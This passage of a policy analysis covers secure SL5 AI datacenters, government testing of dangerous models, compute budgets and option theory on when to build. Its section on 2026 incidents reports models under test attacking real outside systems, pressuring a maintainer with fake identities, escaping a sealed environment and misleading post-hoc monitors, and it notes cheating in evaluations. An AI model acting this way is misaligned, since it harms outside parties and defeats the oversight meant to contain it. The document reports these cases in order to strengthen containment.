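Even if a company runs its model in a secure facility, someone could steal the weights before they get there, from the ordinary datacenter where the company trained the model. Nevo would use early prototypes partly as emergency shelters for models that turn out, after training, to need strong protection.

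Such a facility is also poorly suited to automated AI research, the main reason for building to SL5. AI researchers would need to write new code, run experiments and train new models, and fixed software would make this difficult. A company could protect a finished model there but leave the work on its successor exposed.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Official guidance has only begun to cover these facilities. In July 2026, NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) and took comments until September 25. The draft covers the computing environment, including access, data storage and machine management. It leaves the site, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to separate work. Those include most of the items that take a long time, so the draft is of little help yet to a company planning an SL5 building.

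The draft is voluntary for private companies. But NIST's security publications have often become part of what regulators expect, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Companies may therefore treat the final version as more than advice.

RAND has also been working on a standard for SL3. One of its researchers was due to present it at the NIST workshop in July, alongside talks on SL5 and on NIST's own framework for datacenter security. An SL3 standard would matter to most companies sooner than an SL5 standard, because it isn't clear that most have reached even SL3.

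Public commitments from AI companies fall well short of SL5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers promise protection against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. When Nevo reviewed the companies' plans, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for comparably dangerous models. Both companies may have changed their plans since.

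*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, puts the leading companies' actual security at roughly SL3. The AI Futures Project was more doubtful in August, at least about Anthropic and OpenAI. The essay also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The breach shows that even a closely restricted model can be exposed through a supplier, though using a model is not the same as copying its weights.

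No SL5 datacenter appears to be under construction, although a classified project might not be publicly known. In August, RAND was still recommending detailed design work, even for the simpler kind of facility. On November 30, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging Washington to treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

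### What it would cost

Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars is for full-scale sites that the government would own and operate through partnerships with private companies, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Nevo does not break the figure down, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude. The proposal gives no price for the smaller prototypes.

The figure may overstate the cost of security. The largest ordinary AI datacenters also cost tens of billions of dollars, and much of that goes on chips that a company would buy anyway. The decision depends on the extra cost of making a site secure, but the SL5 draft does not give a cost for any of its requirements.

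If shielding, guards and inspections added 10 percent to the cost of a $30 billion site, the extra cost would be $3 billion. But if a company first built an ordinary site that it could not convert and had no other use for, the extra cost could approach the full $30 billion. Spending a modest amount on design before construction could therefore save far more later.

Besides adding to construction spending, strong security could make it harder for AI companies to do their work. Thiergart warns that separating information as strictly as American government security programs typically do would slow the companies too much. RAND found that protecting research methods from the most capable states could also require limits on remote work, travel and communication.

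Rules that force companies to accept these costs would also be expensive for the industry. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to improve security at AI companies. It judges legally enforced government standards the most likely to stop hostile states, but also the most burdensome. They would need new legislation from Congress, which could add to the lead time before construction began.

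## What must governments have in place to test dangerous models?

A government that wants to test dangerous models needs a site the models cannot escape from, staff and rooms approved for secret work, enough computing power, and a way to get models from their developers. A sealed test network takes weeks to set up, but classified rooms, vetted staff and new legal powers can take years. Under a June 2026 executive order, American developers who cooperate give the government up to 30 days with a new model before sharing it with other partners, so anything that takes longer than a month to arrange must be in place before the model arrives. In late 2026, a lack of staff, money and independence probably limited the American testing center more than a shortage of computers did.

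### What the 2026 incidents revealed about isolation

To find out how well a model can hack, testers give it a simulated network and ask it to find a hidden piece of data. They usually switch off the safeguards that block dangerous requests, because they want to see the model's full abilities. This makes the tested model more dangerous than the version customers use. In 2026, several such models attacked real systems outside the test.

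The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no real-world harm. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert, but the activity had started three days earlier.

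AISI had deliberately given these models internet access so that they could download tools, so the models did not break out of anything. AISI had accepted the same risk with earlier, weaker models. It had no live monitoring designed for the exercise, and the alert came from its general security systems.

On July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which it found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. Its first search missed a fourth such incident, from January, which went unnoticed for about seven months until August. An outside partner had built the exercises, and the models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

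By contrast, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Correct network settings would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, as the company believes, and probably most of what happened at AISI. Such settings don't take long to put in place. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and had restarted them by August 31, after asking its partners to follow new rules. Tests now run without internet access by default. Before a run, testers check the settings, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm it can solve the task without leaving the test. During the run, a live monitor stops any model that exceeds its limits. AISI is adding similar controls, though it said in an October update that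 some work remained.

The OpenAI incident is better evidence for a separate physical site. Good settings offer little protection against a flaw in the software that enforces them, whereas a network with no outside connection can contain a model even when the software fails.

Governments can't yet depend on models to behave well or on monitors to catch those that don't, although relying on either would be cheaper. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured exercise in simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer Claude models. But newer models are not always safer. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Anthropic's live monitors caught this kind of behavior reliably, but monitors that reviewed the model's reasoning afterward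 would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted its statements that the targets were simulated.

### How testers get access to the model

Some tests must be kept secret as well as isolated. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may contain information that would help them build it, and a test based on real military networks could reveal those networks' weaknesses. Governments keep such material in classified rooms, built to rules like those in the draft SL5 standard, and show it only to people with security clearances.

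Testers also have to decide where the model will run. The simplest choice is to leave it in the developer's datacenter and connect to it from the test site. The weights then never move, and the government needs few AI chips of its own. Anthropic's rules for partners are written for this arrangement, since the only outside connection they permit by default is to the model itself.

The drawback is that every question and answer passes through the developer's computers. That would expose classified questions unless the developer's datacenter also had approval for secret work. A model can also reveal information that isn't in the questions. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI placed an AI agent in a closed test environment, and the agent worked out the organization's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of its research.

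The other choice is to bring the weights to a government site, which can then cut every outside connection and keep secret test questions inside. But the government needs enough chips to run the model, and this creates another copy that someone could steal. If the government protects its copy less well than the developer protects the original, a thief will target the government's copy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

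RAND's design for highly secure facilities that only run models could suit tests of dangerous models, because testers use a finished model and can work with a small staff. But the facilities are still at the design stage, so no government can count on having one soon.

Models with openly published weights are easier to obtain because anyone can download them. They also matter more than they used to. AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government can test such models without asking the developer, but it has to supply the chips, so it needs some computing power of its own even if American developers give it generous access to their models.

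### Thirty days with a new model

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already signed with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the agreements support testing in classified environments, and that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

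On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reported that a draft had allowed 90 days.

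Those 30 days are all the warning a test site gets. Suppose the NSA finds that a new model may be able to attack power stations, and the site has no cleared specialist in power systems. If hiring and vetting one takes a year, the specialist starts work 11 months after the access period ends. A classified room or a shipment of chips that takes a year would be just as late. A government therefore has to choose its specialists, rooms and chips before it knows what the next model can do.

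A short period also raises the amount of computing a government needs at one time:

chips needed = chip-hours of testing ÷ (24 × days available)

A chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Suppose a full set of tests takes 300,000 chip-hours, and setup and report writing take ten days. With 90 days of access to the model, 80 are left for testing and the site needs about 156 chips. With 30 days, only 20 are left and the site needs 625 chips, four times as many. If two developers bring models in the same month, it needs 1,250 chips, and most of them may sit idle the month after. Extra staff are harder to add for a month than extra chips.

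Several things can ease the deadline. The order lets developers approach the government while a model is still in development, which could give testers earlier notice. Testers can also practice on older models, and CAISI's agreements allow them to keep testing after release. Results that arrive late can still help defenders and inform the development of later models. But they can't influence the decision to release, and nobody can take back weights that the developer has already published.

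Outsiders can't easily judge whether the government is ready to test dangerous models. The White House finished its testing framework by the August 1 deadline but kept the benchmarks and thresholds classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still not public on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and by then the secrecy had led to a lawsuit (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). If the NSA does get access to every model, overlapping tests will become more common.

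### Owning, reserving or renting the computers

A government can buy its own computers, pay a provider to keep some available, or rent them for each test. The best choice depends on how secret the tests are and how often they happen.

| | Own | Reserve | Rent when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Often years for a new building, less for machines in an existing one | Time to negotiate the contract, then short notice for each test | Short, if enough chips are free |
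| Security | The government sets the rules and controls access | As good as the contract requires, possibly including classified space | Usually ordinary commercial security |
| Loss of value as chips age | The government bears it | The provider bears most of it, but charges for idle time | The provider bears it |

Renting chips suits tests that aren't secret, because the government pays only for the hours it uses. Suppose owning a chip costs $50,000 over four years, including its share of the building and power, and renting one costs $3 an hour. Owning is cheaper only if the government uses the chip for more than about 16,700 hours, or 48 percent of the time. A test site busy one month in three would fall short, though it could lend its machines to other agencies in between.

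Chips also lose value quickly. If the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year, a machine that arrives two years before the first serious test will have lost about half its value by then. Old chips may also lack the memory to run new models well. A classified room ages more slowly, so a government could build the room early, along with its power and cooling, and buy the chips later.

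For classified tests, reserving looks better than renting because few providers are likely to have suitable space free at a month's notice. The contract would have to give the government priority over other customers and specify the security of the building, how many chips the government can claim and how fast. Owning makes most sense for a small, permanent core of machines that hold weights or run the most secret tests.

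The American government already has access to some shared machines. Since late 2024, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federal research centers, has given agencies access to 248 NVIDIA H100 chips at a site in Virginia (*Pioneering the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Running continuously for 30 days, these chips would provide about 179,000 chip-hours, or about 60% of the 300,000 in the example above. But agencies also use them for weather models and benefits services. MITRE's approval covers sensitive unclassified information, so a classified test would have to run elsewhere.

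### Computing power in Britain and the EU

Britain's experience shows how long a public supercomputer can take. In October 2023 the University of Edinburgh announced plans for a national supercomputer 50 times faster than any in the country. In summer 2024 a new Labour government cancelled about £800 million in funding for it, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Edinburgh University supercomputer to get £750m* (2025). The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the "money never existed", The Stack reported. In June 2025 the same government revived the project with up to £750 million.

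Construction of the Edinburgh supercomputer site began in June 2026 and should finish in autumn 2027, according to EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026). That is four years after the first announcement but only about 28 months after the government recommitted the money. On the same schedule, a fully funded project that began in October 2023 could have finished in early 2026. Planners should therefore measure lead time from when the money is secure, and add some time in case the government changes.

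The Edinburgh machine is for general science, so it would help AI testers only if they had a share of its time. The same is true of Isambard-AI in Bristol, the most powerful British supercomputer in service. It ranked 11th in the world in November 2025, and the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* says it was deployed rapidly and lists AI security among its uses.

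Testers must compete with other users for time on Isambard-AI, however. Start-ups backed by a £500 million government fund can receive up to a million chip-hours on it, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That equals nearly 1,400 chips running for a month. Sharing keeps an expensive machine busy, but it leaves testers waiting unless they have a guaranteed right to interrupt other work. It is also unclear whether either machine is secure enough to hold an unreleased model's weights.

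The EU has stronger legal powers than the United States. The Next Web contrasts the voluntary American order with the EU's AI Act, which has mandatory requirements and penalties. It is less clear what computers the EU would use to run its own tests of dangerous models. Buying general research computers would not be enough, because testers also need priority access, isolation and secure storage for model weights.

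### How small a share of the budget is compute

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated in 2026 how much money CAISI needs. The center had about $15 million for the fiscal year: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. With $26 million a year, it could run basic tests on new American and foreign models but would have to drop many of its other duties. It would need $84 million to do all the tasks that the Trump administration has given it.

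Computing is a small part of these budgets. IFP sets it at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overhead, and adds another 10 percent for outside contracts and grants. If those items make up the whole budget, then

compute = total × 0.08 ÷ 1.18.

That gives about $5.7 million for the equipped center and $1.8 million for the limited one, or 7 percent of the total in each case. At $3 per chip-hour, $5.7 million would buy 1.9 million chip-hours, enough to run about 217 chips all year or more than 2,600 for a single month. Since tests come in bursts, running more chips for a shorter time may be more useful, which is another reason to reserve or rent.

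IFP's $84 million estimate makes sense if developers run the models on their own machines and the center pays only for the simulated networks around them. It looks too low if the center has to run large models itself in a classified building. The estimate doesn't include the price of such a building, so a secure test site could cost much more.

Congress hasn't settled on a funding level either. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's figure for a limited center. In June, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would put CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte said it was not yet possible to know how much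 the center needed.

### How long a test stays useful

Recent results on hacking cast doubt on IFP's assumption that most of the work of writing tests comes at the start. IFP argues that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so staff can move on to other jobs. But AISI reports that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has increased. By spring 2026, two models had completed every step of one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. Once every leading model passes a test, officials can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous.

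A simple calculation shows how hard it is to write a test that lasts. If the task length that models can manage doubles every *d* months, and the hardest task in a test is *k* times longer than today's models can manage, then

useful life = *d* × log₂(*k*).

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a test whose hardest task is eight times as long as today's models can manage will last a year. To last five years, it would need a task about 33,000 times as long as they can manage. If models can manage one-hour tasks today, that task would take a person more than 16 working years, and nobody can write and check a realistic test of that size in advance.

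IFP's assumption holds better for other parts of the work. The software that runs tests and records the results can be used for many generations of models. Tests that look for hidden instructions in a foreign model, or check whether safeguards block a known request, may also need only modest changes. But a center needs people to write new tests every year for hacking, and probably for AI research ability. The $84 million estimate may therefore understate the center's cost after the first few years.

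Computing needs could grow as well. AISI found that models perform better when they can use more computing on each task, so a test with a low limit can make a model look safer than it is. AISI has released a tool that ends a test once further runs would add little. This will save some computing, but it isn't clear that it will save enough to offset what models use as they work longer on each task. Staff also have to read the results, because AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

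A government should therefore be wary of buying a large, fixed set of tests. The people who can write the next set are more valuable and harder to hire at short notice.

### Staff, authority and independence

By November 2026, CAISI had lost much of the stability it needed to use more computers well. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration had hired a director in April and fired them within days, the next one had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Other staff had also left, and the center had stopped publishing its research. These details come from an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

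According to the story, the center's funding is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That is less than IFP's $15 million, probably because the technology loan ran only through fiscal 2026. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30, with nothing left for computing. Money alone wouldn't fix the staffing shortage quickly. IFP notes that senior researchers will expect more than the top of the normal federal pay scale, and the House bill caps how many critical technical experts the center can hire. An amendment to remove the cap was withdrawn.

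Better facilities also don't help if developers don't submit models for testing. Executive Order 14409 bars any interpretation that would require a license or approval before release, and developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service notes that the program could miss important models if developers stay out, if the NSA defines covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new funding and leaves unclear who will supply the resources for the tests.

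Government agencies can also have trouble getting access to models. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still couldn't use it, according to IFP. The government can apply pressure in other ways. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced hacking abilities. But an order to suspend one model doesn't give testers reliable access to models, which is one reason some lawmakers want mandatory testing.

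The center's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that White House officials planned to move three of the center's senior staff there, to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The Associated Press later reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but because the center's reports are no longer public, outsiders are unlikely to notice if someone alters them.

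The NSA already has classified buildings and cleared staff, so giving it the work avoids much of the lead time. But one official now both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers have secure facilities and technical staff, already work for the Defense Department, and have contracts that restrict work for outsiders such as AI companies. An extra assessor would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days, so the centers would need to agree on methods and get their staff approved before a model arrives. That preparation would cost far less than a new building and could start at once.

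## When does option theory say to wait, and when to start early?

Option theory favors waiting when the builder cannot recover the money, useful information will arrive whether or not they build, and a year's delay does little harm. It favors starting early when construction takes years and lacking the facility when it is needed would do serious harm. For a safety facility, the choice depends on whether the expected loss from opening a year later exceeds the value of the money saved and information gained by waiting.

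Option theory treats an investment that can be postponed as a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. Economists borrowed the mathematics from stock options, which let the holder buy a share at a fixed price. Someone who uses a stock option gets the share but can no longer wait to see how its price changes. A company that builds a factory also gives up the chance to wait, and the theory counts that loss as a cost of building.

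### What waiting is worth

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains the idea with an imaginary widget factory. The factory can be built instantly for $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At 10 percent interest, the factory's expected earnings are worth $1,100 today, so building it now gives an expected profit of $300.

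The company can do better by waiting a year and building only if the price rises. It gives up the first $100 sale, but it avoids a 50% chance of spending $800 on a factory worth $550. In today's money, this plan is worth $386, which is $86 more than building now. That $86 is the option value, the amount the company gains by keeping its choice open until it knows the new price.

This result assumes that the company cannot recover its money but can build later. If it could resell the factory for $800, it could build now and lose little if that proved to be a mistake. If it had to build today or never, it should build today, because a $300 profit is better than none. The company should also build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the sale it would lose by waiting is worth more than the protection against a fall in the product's price.

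### How far must the benefit exceed the cost?

In the widget example, all the uncertainty ends after a year. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), McDonald and Siegel studied a project whose value keeps changing unpredictably. They found that, on reasonable assumptions, an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) helped make this approach standard.

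In the simplest version, the cost is fixed, the investor can build instantly, and the opportunity never expires. If a finished project would be worth *V* today and its sunk cost is *I*, the investor should start only when *V* reaches

*V\** = *I* × *b* / (*b* − 1),

where

*b* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √{[(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²}.

Here *r* is the interest rate on a safe investment. The volatility, *σ*, measures how widely the project's value swings from year to year. The payout rate, *δ*, is the share of the project's value that the investor gives up each year by waiting, such as the rent an unbuilt apartment block would have earned. The number *b* is always greater than 1, and the closer it is to 1, the higher the threshold.

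When *r* and *δ* are both 4 percent, the formula simplifies to *b* = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/*σ*²). At 20 percent volatility, *b* is 2, so the project must be worth twice its cost. At 40 percent, *b* is about 1.37, and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost. The table shows how the required ratio of value to cost changes with the payout rate when interest stays at 4 percent.

| Volatility | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% | Payout rate 20% |
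|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The well-known advice to wait until benefits are twice the cost therefore holds only when little is lost by waiting. Delaying a safety facility by a year loses the protection it would have given that year. While the danger is remote, that loss is almost nothing, so under option theory it is better to wait. As the danger gets closer, the loss grows and the threshold falls toward the ordinary rule of building whenever the benefits exceed the cost.

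An opportunity that may suddenly disappear also lowers the threshold. In an earlier working paper, also titled *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) let the project's value drop to zero at an unknown date, as when a rival's invention makes a new product worthless before its launch. This risk affects the decision like a higher interest rate, which makes investors less patient in their model. With 20 percent volatility, 4 percent interest and no trend in the project's value, a 10 percent yearly chance of disappearance cuts the threshold from 2.0 to about 1.5.

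This resembles a safety facility's problem more closely than the basic model does. If a single theft would do nearly all the harm, a datacenter meant to prevent it loses most of its value on the day of the theft. But McDonald and Siegel's investor can still build instantly, whereas a secure datacenter takes years.

### What construction time changes

*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) treats construction as a series of payments. Each payment buys the right to make the next, and the company can pause and resume without charge. In the main example, a factory costs $6 million and the company can spend at most $1 million a year. The interest rate is 2 percent, the payout rate is 6 percent and volatility is 20 percent.

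The company should start only if a finished factory would be worth at least $11.02 million today, about twice the $5.65 million present value of the payments. At 40 percent volatility, the cutoff rises to $24.53 million. Part of each cutoff makes up for the earnings the company misses during six years of construction. Without that part, the cutoffs are $7.69 million and $17.11 million, or about 1.4 and 3 times the present value of the payments.

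The cutoff falls as the work advances, because money already spent no longer affects the decision. With $3 million left to pay, the company should continue if the finished factory would be worth at least $5.21 million; with $1 million left, the factory need only be worth $1.82 million. A company can therefore be right to finish a project that it would not start now.

In this model, greater uncertainty delays the start. But Bar-Ilan and Strange showed in 1996 that when an investment takes years to produce revenue, greater uncertainty about demand can lead a company to start sooner, according to Jeon and Nishihara's *Certainty Equivalent and Uncertainty Premium of Time-to-Build* (2024). The company in the 1996 model could abandon the project partway through, which limited its losses.

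Suppose a company is considering a facility that needs a year of preparation costing $10 million, and then another $90 million to finish. At the end of the first year, the company will learn whether yearly earnings will be high or low, which are equally likely. It will collect 20 years of earnings before the market closes if it starts now, or 19 if it waits for the news. This example leaves out interest for simplicity.

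With mild uncertainty, the facility will earn either $8 million or $4 million a year. Starting now gives an even chance of making a $60 million profit or abandoning the project at a loss of $10 million, so it is worth $25 million on average. Waiting gives an even chance of a $52 million profit and otherwise costs nothing, so it is worth $26 million on average, and the company should wait.

Now suppose the earnings will be either $12 million a year or nothing. The average is still $6 million, but the uncertainty is greater. Starting now is worth $65 million and waiting is worth $64 million, so the company should start now.

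In both cases, waiting lets the company avoid an even chance of wasting $10 million, which is worth $5 million. But waiting also brings an even chance of missing one good year, which costs an average of $4 million in the first case and $6 million in the second. Greater uncertainty makes the good years better, but the bad outcome gets no worse because the company can abandon the project. If the facility could open instantly, a company that waited would miss only the current year's earnings. It already knows how large those are, so greater uncertainty about the future would not raise the cost of waiting.

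Majd and Pindyck get a different answer partly because they assume that delay costs a fixed percentage of the project's value, however volatile that value is. This assumption suits a factory with steady earnings, but it fits a safety facility less well because a year's delay may do no harm in most futures and great harm in a few.

Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and found that uncertainty always discourages investment when the lag is short. When the lag is long enough, more uncertainty encourages investment up to a point and then discourages it. Lengthening the lag further widens the range of uncertainty that encourages investment. Very high uncertainty can therefore still favor waiting, even for a slow project.

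### The power company

*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) contains the closest economic model to a safety facility. In the model, an electric utility must meet uncertain demand for power that it cannot store. It pays $100 a year for each kilowatt of idle capacity and $250 a year for each kilowatt it is short. Demand grows by an average of 350 megawatts a year.

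When a plant takes one year to build, a company facing high uncertainty starts construction about a year later than it would with almost no uncertainty. High uncertainty makes the company start slightly earlier if the plant takes eight years.

A company that can build quickly worries mainly about having too much capacity, because it can soon fix a shortage but can never recover the cost of an unneeded plant. If building takes eight years, the company can't fix a shortage quickly either. Uncertainty makes both mistakes more likely, and its two effects on the decision to build roughly cancel. In a version of the model without interest, they cancel exactly for any lag longer than about ten months, and the company should follow the same plan as if it knew demand in advance.

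This result does not depend on being able to abandon construction, so it is more useful for a government that could not easily stop a half-built project. When Bar-Ilan and colleagues doubled the penalty for a shortage, the company with the eight-year lag started roughly ten months earlier.

The comparison has limits. The utility's shortage ends when the new plant opens, but the harm from a stolen model may continue after the secure site opens, which favors starting earlier than the utility would. The utility also faces steadily growing demand and will almost certainly use its plant eventually, whereas a government may never need the secure site it builds, which favors starting later.

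Studies of companies partly support both predictions. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that uncertainty reduced investment in a panel of American manufacturers. But Jeon and Nishihara cite a study of American copper mines in which uncertainty encouraged projects that took time to build. They think the construction time may explain the difference but say this needs testing. These studies are better evidence of what companies did than of what they should have done.

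### A rule for an unknown deadline

A safety facility earns no revenue. Its benefit is the loss it prevents, which it can do only if it opens before it is needed. In the option model, the uncertain date of that need therefore replaces the uncertain price.

Suppose for now that the loss would happen all at once. A facility that is open when the need arises prevents it, and one that opens later is useless. With a lead time of *L* years, a project started today opens in *L* years, and one started a year from now opens in *L* + 1 years. There are three cases:

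- If the need arises before year *L*, both projects are too late, and the extra year makes no difference.
- If it arises after year *L* + 1, both are ready, and again the extra year makes no difference.
- If it arises between the two dates, only the project started today prevents the loss.

Postponing the start by a year therefore does harm only if the need arises between the original completion date and the new one, a year later. If *q* is the probability of that and *H* is the loss the facility would prevent, the expected loss from postponing is *q* × *H*.

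Postponing also has benefits. The builder keeps the money for another year and earns interest on it at rate *r*. The facility will be a year younger whenever the need arises, which saves a share *a* of its cost in ageing. And the builder may learn something during the year that improves the decision, which is worth *E*. If the facility costs *I*, the builder should start now when

*q* × *H* > (*r* + *a*) × *I* + *E*.

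For example, suppose the interest rate is 4 percent, the facility loses 10 percent of its value a year, and there is a 5 percent chance that the need will fall in the critical year. If the builder would learn nothing by waiting another year, they should start when the loss from not having the facility in time is more than 2.8 times its cost.

The rule only compares starting now with starting a year from now, so it doesn't establish that the facility is worth building at all. For that, the loss multiplied by the chance that the need comes after the opening date must exceed the full cost. If the facility could only ever be useful in the critical year, which has a 5 percent chance, the loss would have to be more than 20 times the cost.

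Under this rule, if a datacenter takes four years to build, the chance that it will be needed within the next four years doesn't affect when to start it. News that AI timelines are shorter than expected can even weaken the case for building it, because the need becomes more likely to arise before the datacenter opens and less likely to arise afterward. The same news strengthens the case for quick measures.

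That implication no longer holds if harm continues for as long as the facility is missing. A government without a test site, for example, may miss dangers in each new generation of models. Postponing the site by a year then loses a year of protection if the need has arrived by the original opening date. The decision therefore depends on the chance that the need has arrived by that date, which is usually much larger than the chance that it arrives in one particular year. If the chance of arrival by the opening date is 50 percent, a yearly loss of 0.28 times the facility's cost is enough to justify starting, one-tenth of the figure for a single loss.

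For a secure datacenter, the right version of the option model depends on whether a single theft would do most of the damage or the theft of each new AI model would add a separate loss. Someone who expects to need the datacenter early should settle this question before giving up on a slow project.

Uncertainty about the lead time also affects when to start. Jeon and Nishihara prove that for a project with lasting revenue, an unpredictable construction time makes earlier investment worthwhile. Because of interest, a company gains more from finishing a year early than it loses from finishing a year late. The proof doesn't apply to a facility with a deadline, which may lose all its value if it opens late. Delays can last more than a decade, as with the Finnish nuclear reactor Olkiluoto 3, which was begun in 2005, due in 2009 and finished in 2022. A planner should calculate *q* for each plausible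 lead time and average the results, weighted by likelihood.

### What would another year teach?

Information helps only if it arrives in time and could change the decision. In the rule, *E* is roughly the chance that a year's news would lead to stopping or redesigning the project, multiplied by the money this would save. With a 10 percent chance of learning that the whole facility would be a waste, *E* would be 10 percent of its cost. In the earlier example, the loss would then have to be 4.8 times the cost, rather than 2.8, to justify starting now.

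*E* is probably small for evidence about AI timelines, because forecasts are unlikely to narrow enough in time to help. It is larger for evidence about design, because a builder who guessed wrong about the unsettled parts of the SL5 standard might have to start again.

Waiting works best when a known question is about to be settled. Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, models companies that expect a one-time tax change but don't know the new rate. They stop investing shortly before the change and catch up afterward. If the change is far off, they keep investing. Waiting makes sense for them only because each opportunity will probably still be there later. If competitors could take it immediately, companies would race to invest.

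A builder who expects a decisive revision of the SL5 standard within months is in a similar position to Stokey's companies, at least when it comes to construction. But the chance to influence a chip's design may pass before then, so the expected revision could justify delaying construction but not talks with chip designers.

Some information arrives only if someone starts. Pindyck changes the widget example so that the factory costs $1,200 and the company must build it this year or never. The factory's expected earnings are still worth $1,100, so building it would lose money on average. If the company can pay $50 for research that reveals next year's price, though, it would build only if the price were going to rise, and its expected profit would be $150. Someone who simply compared total costs and benefits would have rejected the project before the research began.

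Pindyck credits the general result to a 1981 model by Roberts and Weitzman, in which each stage of a project reduces uncertainty about its value. Early stages can then be worth paying for even when the whole project looks like a loss. A prototype weight enclave may be such a stage, since researchers won't learn by waiting whether they can work under its data limits. The argument doesn't extend to a full-scale datacenter if a much smaller one would provide the same information.

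### The two irreversibilities

Environmental economists have faced a similar problem. Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) studied decisions that permanently use up a natural resource. They concluded that when better information may come later, a planner should be more reluctant to destroy the resource than a comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests. A planner who preserves the resource can still decide to use it later.

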